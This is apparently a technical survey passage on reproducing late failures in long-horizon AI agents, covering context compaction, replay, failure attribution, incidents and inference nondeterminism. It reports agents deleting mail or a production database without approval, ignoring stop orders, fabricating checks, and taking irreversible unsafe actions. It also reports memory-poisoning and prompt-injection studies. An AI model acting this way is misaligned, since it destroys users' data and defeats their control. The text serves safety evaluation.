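# Testing the safety of stateful long-horizon agents with reproducible simulation and replay

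## Agent state and why late failures are hard to reproduce

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model's output triggers actions, such as searching files, sending mail or editing a database, and the results go back to the model as new input. A stateful, long-horizon agent takes dozens or hundreds of these actions on one task and leaves behind notes, files and changed accounts. Evaluators test these agents for safety by running them in a controlled setting and checking what happened. Some failures appear only late in a run, after a lot of this state has accumulated, and don't recur when the evaluator runs the agent again.

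Engineers who build databases and other distributed systems have long had the same trouble reproducing bugs that depend on timing. They deal with it by recording and replaying runs, restoring saved states, simulating a whole system from one random seed, and injecting faults. Most of these methods rely on a program that does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. A language model often doesn't, and that difference determines how much of each method carries over to agents.

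### The agent loop

The *harness* is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness runs it, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A *step* is one model call, together with the action it leads to and the result. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of all the steps in a run.

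Codex sends the whole history with every call instead of relying on the model service to remember earlier calls, so the prompt for step 62 contains everything the model has to go on at that step. A model accepts only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at a time, so when the history passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Engineers call this *context compaction*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most harnesses the shorter version is a summary written by the model itself. Summaries lose information. In Codex, part of the shorter version is an encrypted item, which an evaluator can store and send back but cannot read to check whether a particular instruction is still there.

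### A mail assistant that deletes 200 messages

In an invented case, a user asks a mail assistant to tidy an inbox and tells it never to delete anything without asking. The assistant saves that rule as a note in its memory folder, then starts sorting and labelling. At step 40 the history has grown too long, so the harness compacts it into a summary that covers the tidying but omits the rule. The note is still on disk, but nothing prompts the harness to load it again. At step 61 the assistant tries to archive 200 old newsletters, but the mail server times out, and at step 62 the assistant deletes them.

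This is a realistic concern. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent reloads a project's main instruction file after a compaction, but rules tied to particular folders are lost with the conversation and return only when the agent next accesses a matching file. Goldman (2026) reported that in February 2026 an agent emptied the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. Yue blamed compaction in a post that Willison quotes.

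*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs of a scenario very close to the invented case. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted mail without approval afterwards. The summary had dropped the user's rule in 75 sessions, but only 28 of those ended in a deletion. So even if a rerun loses the rule again, it is more likely than not to end without a deletion.

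### Four kinds of state

An evaluator who wants step 62 back has to know what was in place just before it. That state sits in four places:

- *Visible history* is the text in the prompt at that step. For the mail assistant it is the summary from step 40 plus everything since.
- *Persistent memory* is whatever the agent wrote in one step or session and can read in a later one, here the note with the rule.
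- *Environment state* is everything the tools act on: the mailbox, its folders, the user's account.
- *Process state* is what the running program holds and does not write to its files, such as a login token, a cache, or the position that a random-number generator has reached in its stream.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish history, environment and process in much the same way. Persistent memory should be listed separately because it outlives the session. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that most evaluations are episodic, resetting the agent after every task, while agents in long-term use carry over notes, permissions, credentials and unfinished commitments. A bad note from one session can cause a failure weeks later. If an evaluator clears the memory and reruns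 only the last session, the rerun lacks the note that caused the failure.

Process state is the easiest of the four to miss, since copying every file does not capture it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, give an example from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. They re-executed the code from a recorded run that had logged in 20 times, using two treatments of the random-number generator. Both gave the same printed output, database contents and verdict, but the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens under one treatment and the same token every time under the other. Liu and Lu then logged out and tried the first token again. It still worked when there were 20 tokens, but when there was only one, logging out had cancelled it and the app refused the request. The app kept its list of cancelled tokens in the running program, so comparing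 the databases could not reveal this difference.

### One step as a transition

A little notation makes it clearer where runs can part ways. At step *t*, write hₜ for the visible history, mₜ for persistent memory, sₜ for environment state and pₜ for process state. Let rₜ be the part of memory that the harness has retrieved for this step. Then:

> aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ, rₜ )
>
> (oₜ, sₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁, pₜ₊₁) = F(aₜ, sₜ, mₜ, pₜ, uₜ)

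In the first line, the harness samples an action aₜ from the probabilities π that the model assigns, given the history and the retrieved memory. In the second, the tools and the harness return a result oₜ and a new state, which depend on the action, the old state, and outside inputs uₜ such as the clock time, a server's delay, or a new message from someone else. The next history hₜ₊₁ is the old one with aₜ and oₜ added, unless the harness compacts it. The separation between the memory store and the retrieved memory follows *From Storage to Experience* (2026), and *EvoMemBench* (2026) has a similar rule for updating memory after each step.

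Compaction is usually a model call too, so it adds another random draw. In the mail example, chance affected the run at three points: the summary at step 40 left out the rule, the server timed out at step 61, and the model's reply at step 62 was a deletion. A *boundary* is a point where the run takes in something that its own code does not determine. If the complete starting state and everything that crosses the boundaries are fixed, the rest of the run is determined.

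Model replies vary mainly because the harness, or the service behind it, samples each token from a probability distribution. Setting the *temperature* (the parameter that controls how far sampling strays from the most likely token) to zero removes this randomness, but small numerical differences in how providers run the model remain. Tools vary as well. Bolin notes that some tool servers can change the list of tools they offer mid-conversation, and that an early version of Codex listed the same tools in an inconsistent order, which altered the prompt. The clock matters when a request depends on the date, since "mail from the last 24 hours" will cover different messages tomorrow. If the harness runs two tool calls at once, the operating system's scheduling can decide which finishes first, and perhaps whether one reads a file before the other changes it.

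### Five meanings of "reproduced"

When an evaluator reports having reproduced a failure, the word can mean any of the following.

1. *Same bytes*: the recorded output is identical, character for character.
2. *Same actions*: the agent makes the same tool calls with the same arguments in the same order, whatever the wording around them.
3. *Same final state*: the mailbox, files and databases end up alike.
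4. *Same verdict*: the *oracle*, the check that decides whether a run passed or failed, gives the same answer.
5. *Same failure rate*: over many runs, the failure happens as often as before. No single rerun can establish this.

The number of runs that count as reproduced depends heavily on what has to match. Liu and Lu re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs without a live model. When they required the same printed text, database changes and verdict, 42 runs qualified. Without the text requirement, 66 did. When only the verdict had to match, 70 did, and the remaining run never finished within the time limit. Most of the text mismatches were caused by login tokens with different expiry times. These differences are harmless when the code is fixed in advance, but a live model would read a different prompt and might act on it. In four runs, the text and verdict were identical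 but the phone app's database held different rows.

An agent can reach the same decision through different actions, or different decisions through the same actions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on synthetic finance tasks. One configuration reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On three cases, another configuration repeated its tool sequence across runs but changed its decision. Agreement rates also depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that a system that gives one label 90% of the time and a second label otherwise will give the same label across three runs 73% of the time, but across eight runs only 43% of the time.

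Getting the same final grade is weak evidence that a replay reproduced the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states and continued each with a fixed script in place of a model, in an environment where tools failed at random 20% of the time. Twenty of the restored runs departed from the original, but all 24 got the same final grade as before. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in teams of agents, likewise warns that a recurring failure does not show that the replay preserved the original context.

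Which meaning an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Debugging how the mail harness handles timeouts requires the same actions up to step 61. A perfect copy of one bad run would not support the claim that compaction makes deletions more common, because that claim is about rates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who draws conclusions from a replay to state whether they need exact or only statistical agreement, and to report how much of it they measured.

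### How small differences compound

Suppose a rerun matches the original at each step with probability 0.99. The chance that all of 100 steps match is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.999 per step it is 90%, and at 0.95 it is 0.6%. The calculation assumes that each step has the same probability of matching given that every earlier step matched, but it doesn't require the steps to be fully independent.

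For exact wording, 0.99 is far too high. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeats of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, even at temperature zero. Two of those temperature-zero runs shared their first 93 tokens of reasoning and then phrased the next sentence differently. One went on to search a single file for the code it needed, patched the wrong place and failed the task. The other searched the whole directory and produced a correct fix.

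An average per-step match rate can also mislead. If half of an evaluator's tasks always match at every step and the other half match at 0.98 per step, the average is still 0.99, but about 57% of 100-step reruns will match throughout, more than if every task matched at 0.99 per step. Multiplying per-step rates is also a poor way to predict whether long tasks succeed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long, dependent workflows, reports that the model gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks when given them individually. If the subtasks were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the grader skips many intermediate checks in a chain, and part is probably real competence. A run can recover from a mistake and still pass, but a rerun that differs from the original at any step can no longer match it throughout.

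If each of the mail assistant's 62 model replies has a 0.99 chance of matching the original, the chance that they all match is about 54%. The server also has to time out at step 61. If it does that on one call in 50, roughly 1% of full reruns will retrace the original path to the deletion. Even that estimate is optimistic, since most of the sessions in which Wang and colleagues' agent had lost the rule ended with no deletion. Other paths may also lead to deleted mail. An evaluator who finds one learns something about the failure rate but has not reproduced the original failure.

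### Methods for getting a late failure back

Each of the methods below removes some of that chance or measures it.

- In record and replay, evaluators save what crossed the boundaries during a run, then run the harness again and serve it the saved results.
- With *snapshots*, they save a copy of the state at one step, restore it later, and measure how closely the restored run matches the original (its *replay fidelity*).
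- In *branching*, they start several continuations from a restored step, some with one thing changed and some, the *control branches*, with nothing changed, so that they can tell the effect of the change from chance.
- Repeated runs, with the right statistics, give an estimate of how often a failure occurs and how uncertain that estimate is.
- In *deterministic simulation*, the agent works in an artificial world where a single *seed*, the number that fixes every draw of a pseudo-random generator, also fixes time, scheduling and faults.
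- In property-based testing, a program generates many sequences of events, checks each against a rule such as "no deletion without approval", and cuts any failing sequence down to a shorter one that still fails.
- In *fault injection*, evaluators cause errors, delays or corrupted results on purpose, so that nobody has to wait for the mail server to time out by itself.

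## What recorded runs and incidents show about late failures

An evaluator who cannot reproduce a failure can still study its record. In 2026, researchers annotated thousands of finished trajectories, and users and companies published accounts of agents that went wrong in ordinary use. These records show when an error first occurred and what information the agent had at the time, but they are much weaker evidence about why the run failed.

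### Errors that enter early

In one recorded run, an agent in a simulated company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renames its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else, and then spends 81 turns reporting that it is waiting for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how far a visible failure can be from the error that caused it.

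They then traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to each failure. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failures by teams of agents answering benchmark questions. Anthropic's model Claude annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, such as the step where the error entered, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and whether any agent reacted.

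In the Who&When runs, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. The most common origin, in 42% of the 95 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent stated a fact it had never looked up or reported a check it had never made.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on, so agents ignored the evidence in 88% of the runs that had it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an orchestrating agent noticed a loop and changed its next action but kept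 the false belief that caused it.

Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state from a snapshot taken just before the error would have been enough to save 35 runs. In 56, the flaw was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored run would repeat it.

The study reports no systematic human check of Claude's annotations, but Who&When includes human labels for the decisive step, the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The origin Claude identified fell within one step of the labelled one in 52 of 88 runs. It was earlier in 37 and later in 11. The researchers reviewed those 11 by hand and found that in most, the agents had fixed the labelled mistake and a different, uncorrected one had led to the failure. A bigger weakness is that the sample contains only failed runs. Agents in successful runs may ignore just as much contradicting evidence, and if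 so, the 72% does little to explain why these runs failed. The runs are also short for a study of long horizons, with a median of 33 steps in one part of Who&When and 9 in the other, and none changed a shared or outside system.

Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw text of all 184 Who&When runs, so their result does not depend on Claude's reading. They found that in 26 of the 58 runs in the hand-crafted part (45%), the model provider's content filter had rejected a call and crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and graders scored that answer. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25 failures. Some of these runs may have failed anyway because of earlier mistakes.

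### After the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of longer runs, including successful ones. They analysed 2,518 trajectories: 1,851 from tasks in a computer terminal, 565 from software repair and 102 from bioinformatics. Terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, counting a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

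Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents went on to fail the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never acknowledged the error, and in 72.6% they kept issuing new actions or declared the task done. The paper calls the combination of all three a "failure signature", but it occurred in only 13.7% of runs. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. The paper describes its findings on recovery and self-detection as directional because they rest on smaller samples.

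In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so reading only the end of the log would miss most of these failures. A run scored as solved can also include a harmful action. In one such run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A safety audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. Many came late in long runs, as the context filled up. A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The count is rough because the two models that judged the candidates disagreed more about whether an action was unsafe than about any other question.

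Mistakes also clustered. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from step to step. Some surely do, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a similar pattern even if no error made another more likely. For example, if 95% of runs had a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, the other 5% had a 60% chance, and all runs were equally long, the pooled error rate would be about 2% after a correct step and 46% after a wrong one.

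### What a failure label means

Researchers usually summarise such readings with a taxonomy, a fixed list of failure types. Rahman and colleagues used 88 types in 10 families and had a language model assign one type to each of 6,967 mistakes. When a second model repeated the work, agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for the family but only 0.30 for the exact type, so they draw no conclusions from individual types.

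Even an accurate label can cover very different problems. Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification". The underlying error was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread result in four and a defective task description in two. A developer would need to know which of these errors had occurred in order to fix the failure.

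Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a tool that automates more of the labelling. It turns tool specifications and policies into rules that a program can check, such as no deletion without the user's confirmation, and logs every violation step by step. A model then uses the log to pick the "critical failure step", the first error from which the run could not recover. On 115 hand-annotated failed trajectories, AgentRx located this step 23.6 percentage points more accurately than prompting a model directly. The violation log deserves more trust than the choice of critical step, because a transcript shows whether an agent deleted something without confirmation, but whether the run could still have recovered depends on continuations that never happened.

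Models used to read transcripts at scale also make mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on terminal runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy on software runs rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct. When the models only had to say whether a software run had failed, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures. Newer models may do better, and a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on their labels located mistakes more accurately than the large ones.

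### Incidents in deployed agents

Benchmark runs rarely have real accounts and data at stake. Incidents do, but the record is usually much poorer.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the courses' database. Nolan (2026) covered the case for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it manages. The file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, and the agent started to create duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. While it did so, he copied over an archive from the old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked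 the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then judged that deleting through Terraform would be cleaner and ran the command to destroy everything in the state file.

The command removed 2.5 years of student submissions along with the automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. By this account, the same command would have removed only duplicates if the agent had run it before unpacking the archive. Grigorev accepts the blame for ignoring the agent's advice to keep the two projects separate and for letting it run commands without review. The account quotes a few of the agent's messages but does not include the full trajectory, so readers cannot check whether the agent had looked at what the old file listed before it ran the command.

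Even less is documented about Summer Yue's inbox, which an agent called OpenClaw started deleting after a compaction. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue mentions having removed every "be proactive" instruction she found in the agent's files. She may have missed one and had not yet worked that part out. The published accounts do not include the prompt from before and after the compaction, so it remains Yue's inference that the compaction dropped her instruction. A lost instruction also would not explain why the agent carried on after Yue ordered it to stop three times in about two minutes, as screenshots on Willison's weblog show. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished, but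 the screenshots don't show whether it did. The extent of the damage is also unclear, since the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete emails.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company changed the harness on March 26, 2026 to drop the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness dropped it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The change had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Engineers struggled to reproduce the problem, partly because it occurred only in stale sessions and partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. They took over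 a week to confirm the cause.

This explanation is better supported than Yue's because engineers could identify the faulty code. Outsiders still cannot tell how many sessions the bug affected or which complaints it caused, because Anthropic had also lowered the model's default reasoning effort during the same weeks.

Some accounts can't be checked. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (2026) repeats a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files, but the Reddit post it came from no longer exists. Even well-documented incidents don't show how often such failures happen. In the compaction experiment by the other Wang and colleagues, most sessions that lost the user's rule ended without a deletion, and users have little reason to post about sessions like those.

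### Harmful content that outlasts a session

Some failures start with a bad note saved in an earlier session. Researchers study these mostly by planting content in an agent's persistent memory and checking whether it resurfaces. *MemSecBench* (2026) tracks such content from storage through later use and attempted repair, and every combination of harness and model it tested was susceptible. The planted content isn't always an obviously malicious command. In one of the paper's examples, the agent drops the time limit from a temporary instruction when saving it, so the instruction becomes a standing rule.

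*AgentCanary* (2026) reports that most agents rarely check stored notes as carefully as they check new external input. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception, so this behavior is not inherent to agents with memory. How a user asks an agent to save things also matters. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tests agents that pick up misleading social content during background activity hidden from the user. Agents stored none of this content when given the weakest prompt to save, but with the strongest prompt and no web search to correct them, the content changed the result in about three-quarters of later tests in fresh sessions.

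Clearing the memory folder may not be enough to isolate a test. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed goals on to later agents through shared files, even with their memory tool switched off. Errors can also persist in memory without an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) measures errors in a store that only the agent writes to. The store admits new records based on whether they agree with existing ones, so a majority of wrong records can keep corrections out. The paper does not claim that this applies to deployed memory systems, which use richer admission rules.

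In these studies, the researchers planted the content or built the store. The results are good evidence that a bad record can influence a later session, but they can't establish how often this happens in ordinary use. To trace a bad record, an evaluator needs the log of the session in which the agent wrote it and a log of which records the agent retrieved later.

### Cause and coincidence in a safety benchmark

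Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label assigned from a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They cite MAST, the taxonomy that includes "incorrect verification", because its creators report that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. Their own attempt to learn from labels shows that a striking percentage can easily arise without any causal effect.

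Pakhomov and Nijkamp wanted to know which route into the agent's input is most dangerous. They used ActBench, a safety benchmark with 24,000 trajectories and 300 pairs of tasks, where each pair has a harmless version and a version with an attack. They could label the route for 266 pairs. In 225 of these, the attack arrived in a service response, the data that an outside service returns to the agent. In the other 41, it came through local files, memory or tool descriptions.

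Of 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% came through service responses. This share almost entirely reflects the choice of tasks in the benchmark, since 84.6% of the labelled pairs used that route. The success rate per attempt was similar, at 57.9% for service responses and 56.5% for the local routes, so the 84.9% figure is not a strong reason to defend service responses first.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also adjusted for the type of harmful behaviour and the method of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 means equal odds of success by either route. Its 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with service responses being considerably safer than the local routes or considerably more dangerous. Only one attack method occurred with both routes, which severely limited the adjustment.

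The order reversed when the researchers counted only runs where they could locate the agent's first contact with the attack, to 58.5% for service responses and 65.8% for local routes. This comparison is lopsided, because they could locate that contact in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones. The local figure fell below the 70% minimum they had set before seeing any outcomes, so they declared the whole measurement non-evaluable. The two groups of tasks also differed without an attack, since agents failed 13.5% of the harmless service tasks and 8.8% of the harmless local ones.

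More transcripts of the same tasks would not fix this. To separate the route's effect from the task's, researchers have to hold the task and the agent's situation fixed, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. Few do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers that analyse agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state from the middle of a run and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three.

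## Why the same model call gives different outputs

An evaluator who restores an agent halfway through a run and lets it continue has to call the model again, and the same prompt can produce a different reply. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the server usually picks each token at random. The rest arises because the arithmetic that produces the token probabilities gives slightly different results depending on how busy the server is. Setting a seed makes the random picks repeatable but doesn't remove these differences in the probabilities.

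### Drawing a token

For each token it writes, a language model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The server converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token *i* and T is the temperature. Suppose that at step 62 the mail assistant's next token can be "retry", "ask" or "delete", with logits of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 52%, 29% and 19%. At 0.5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. At temperature 0 the formula is undefined, so the server takes the token with the largest logit, a method called *greedy decoding*.

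One way to make the draw is the Gumbel-max method. The server adds random noise to each log-probability and picks the token with the largest total:

> token = argmaxᵢ ( log pᵢ + gᵢ ), where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Each uᵢ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The method picks token *i* with probability exactly pᵢ because −log uᵢ behaves like the waiting time, in minutes, for a random event that happens once a minute on average. Dividing it by pᵢ gives the waiting time for an event that happens pᵢ times a minute on average. The token with the largest total is the one whose event happens first. Because the rates add up to one, token *i*'s event happens first with probability pᵢ.

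With random numbers of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80, the mail assistant's draw at temperature 1 goes like this:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retry | 52% | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.84 |
| ask | 29% | −1.25 | 0.09 | −1.16 |
| delete | 19% | −1.65 | 1.50 | −0.15 |

The draw selects "delete", although it is the least likely of the three. An evaluator who saved the noise could repeat this draw, provided the probabilities came out the same. Saving the seed is enough, since the server can regenerate the noise from it.

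However, the seed must be set separately for each request. If all the requests on a server drew random numbers from a single stream, a new request could change the numbers the others receive. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, avoids this by computing the Gumbel noise from a seed that the user sends with each request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the same inputs and seed then always give the same token, even at temperatures above zero. The inputs here are the logits, and an ordinary server does not guarantee that these will be the same.

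### How other users' traffic changes the arithmetic

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. As a result, the order of addition can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is exactly 1012. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 after each addition, so the answer is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1000 and the second gives 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010.

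The errors inside a model are usually much smaller than this, but there are a great many of them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produces 102 different sums.

The order of addition changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in a *batch* whose size varies with demand. The programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), called *kernels*, divide the work according to the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a row of four numbers, *a* to *d*. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between two processors to keep both busy and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch has four rows, each processor can take whole rows, so the kernel adds each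 row from left to right. These are the two orders from the example above.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that, given exactly the same batch of requests, the calculation that produces a model's logits normally gives the same bits every time. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel processors finish, but this is mostly not the cause. The result can change with the size and shape of the batch, although no text leaks from one request to another. Because a user cannot control or see who else is sending requests, the server looks random to that user.

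A change in the last digits of a logit rarely changes the token, because the leading token is usually well ahead, but it can when the top candidates are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared greedy decoding in batches of different sizes with a fixed reference, using five open-weight models on maths and coding problems. The token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of the positions where the two outputs had agreed so far. For four of the five models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates.

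Those rates are low per token, but an agent that writes 10,000 tokens would almost certainly hit at least one change, and one is enough to alter the rest of the output because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under ordinary mixed traffic. The two outputs typically shared hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After it, most pairs had almost no further run of tokens in common.

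Thinking Machines Lab measured the combined effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, and letting each reply run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

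Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size under greedy decoding. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Two laboratories that run the same weights on the same tasks at temperature zero can therefore report different scores without either making a mistake.

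### Ways to remove the variation, and what they cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower, since a kernel that can't adapt to the batch often leaves part of the GPU idle. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS built similar kernels into SGLang and reported an average slowdown of about 34%. It recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

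On a shared server, making one request repeatable slows down the others in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching on the deterministic mode cut the server's output from 931 tokens a second to 415, because the mode's slower kernels handled the whole batch.

The LLM-42 system lets the fast kernels generate tokens first, then checks them. It recomputes a fixed-size window of recent tokens, always adding numbers in the same order. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If one differs, the server keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check, so the 11-request test ran at 911 tokens a second.

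MarginGate checks even less. Most changes happen at near-ties, so it recomputes a token only when the gap between the top two logits falls below a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B it checked about 19% of tokens and added 29% to the running time, whereas LLM-42 added about 65%. Its guarantee is weaker because it misses any change that occurs above the threshold. Chu and colleagues picked the lowest threshold at which every run on a set of maths problems matched the reference. For their other three datasets, they report the overhead at that threshold but not the match rate. On a reasoning model with many near-ties, MarginGate had to check half the tokens and was slower than LLM-42. It also covers only greedy decoding.

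CORUN keeps the fast kernels but always runs them on batches of the same shape. It processes each prompt separately and, when generating replies, fills empty places in the batch with dummy tokens. It also ties the random numbers to the request. Zhao and colleagues report 15% to 324% more output than with batch-invariant kernels. Most of the benefit depends on running many requests at once. With a single active request, CORUN was slower than batch-invariant kernels once it padded the batch beyond 64 places. It would therefore suit an evaluator who runs hundreds of agents in parallel better than one who replays a single failure.

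Published speed comparisons conflict for workloads in which every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to frequent checking, since with 256 requests running, about four are due for a check at every decoding step. They also found that LLM-42 discarded 45% of the tokens it generated with a *mixture-of-experts* model, compared with 24% for an ordinary model of similar size. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference may send a token to a different sub-network, and the original calculation and the check then have little in common. An evaluator choosing between these systems should time them on the model and load that the tests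 will use.

### What "deterministic" should mean

All these systems are presented as deterministic, but until recently nobody had defined determinism for a whole server. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a fixed model and a deployment in which everything that can affect the numerical results is also fixed. The server is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator get bit-for-bit identical logits and the same tokens at every position both replies reach.

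The definition covers everything a server might do differently from one request to the next, and batch size is only one such thing. Qin and colleagues tested four:

- *Batching*: the same prompt alone and in company.
- *Chunking*: a long prompt read whole or in pieces of various sizes.
- *Prefill and decode*: the same text as part of a prompt, which the server reads many tokens at a time (*prefill*), or as the model's own output, which it produces one token at a time (*decode*).
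- *Cache reuse*: a prompt read from scratch, or with intermediate results that the server had kept from an earlier request.

They tried the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, each with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang with Triton passed every batching and chunking test but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode. On Gemma3-4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category:

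| Gemma3-4B, deterministic mode | Batching | Chunking | Prefill and decode | Cache reuse |
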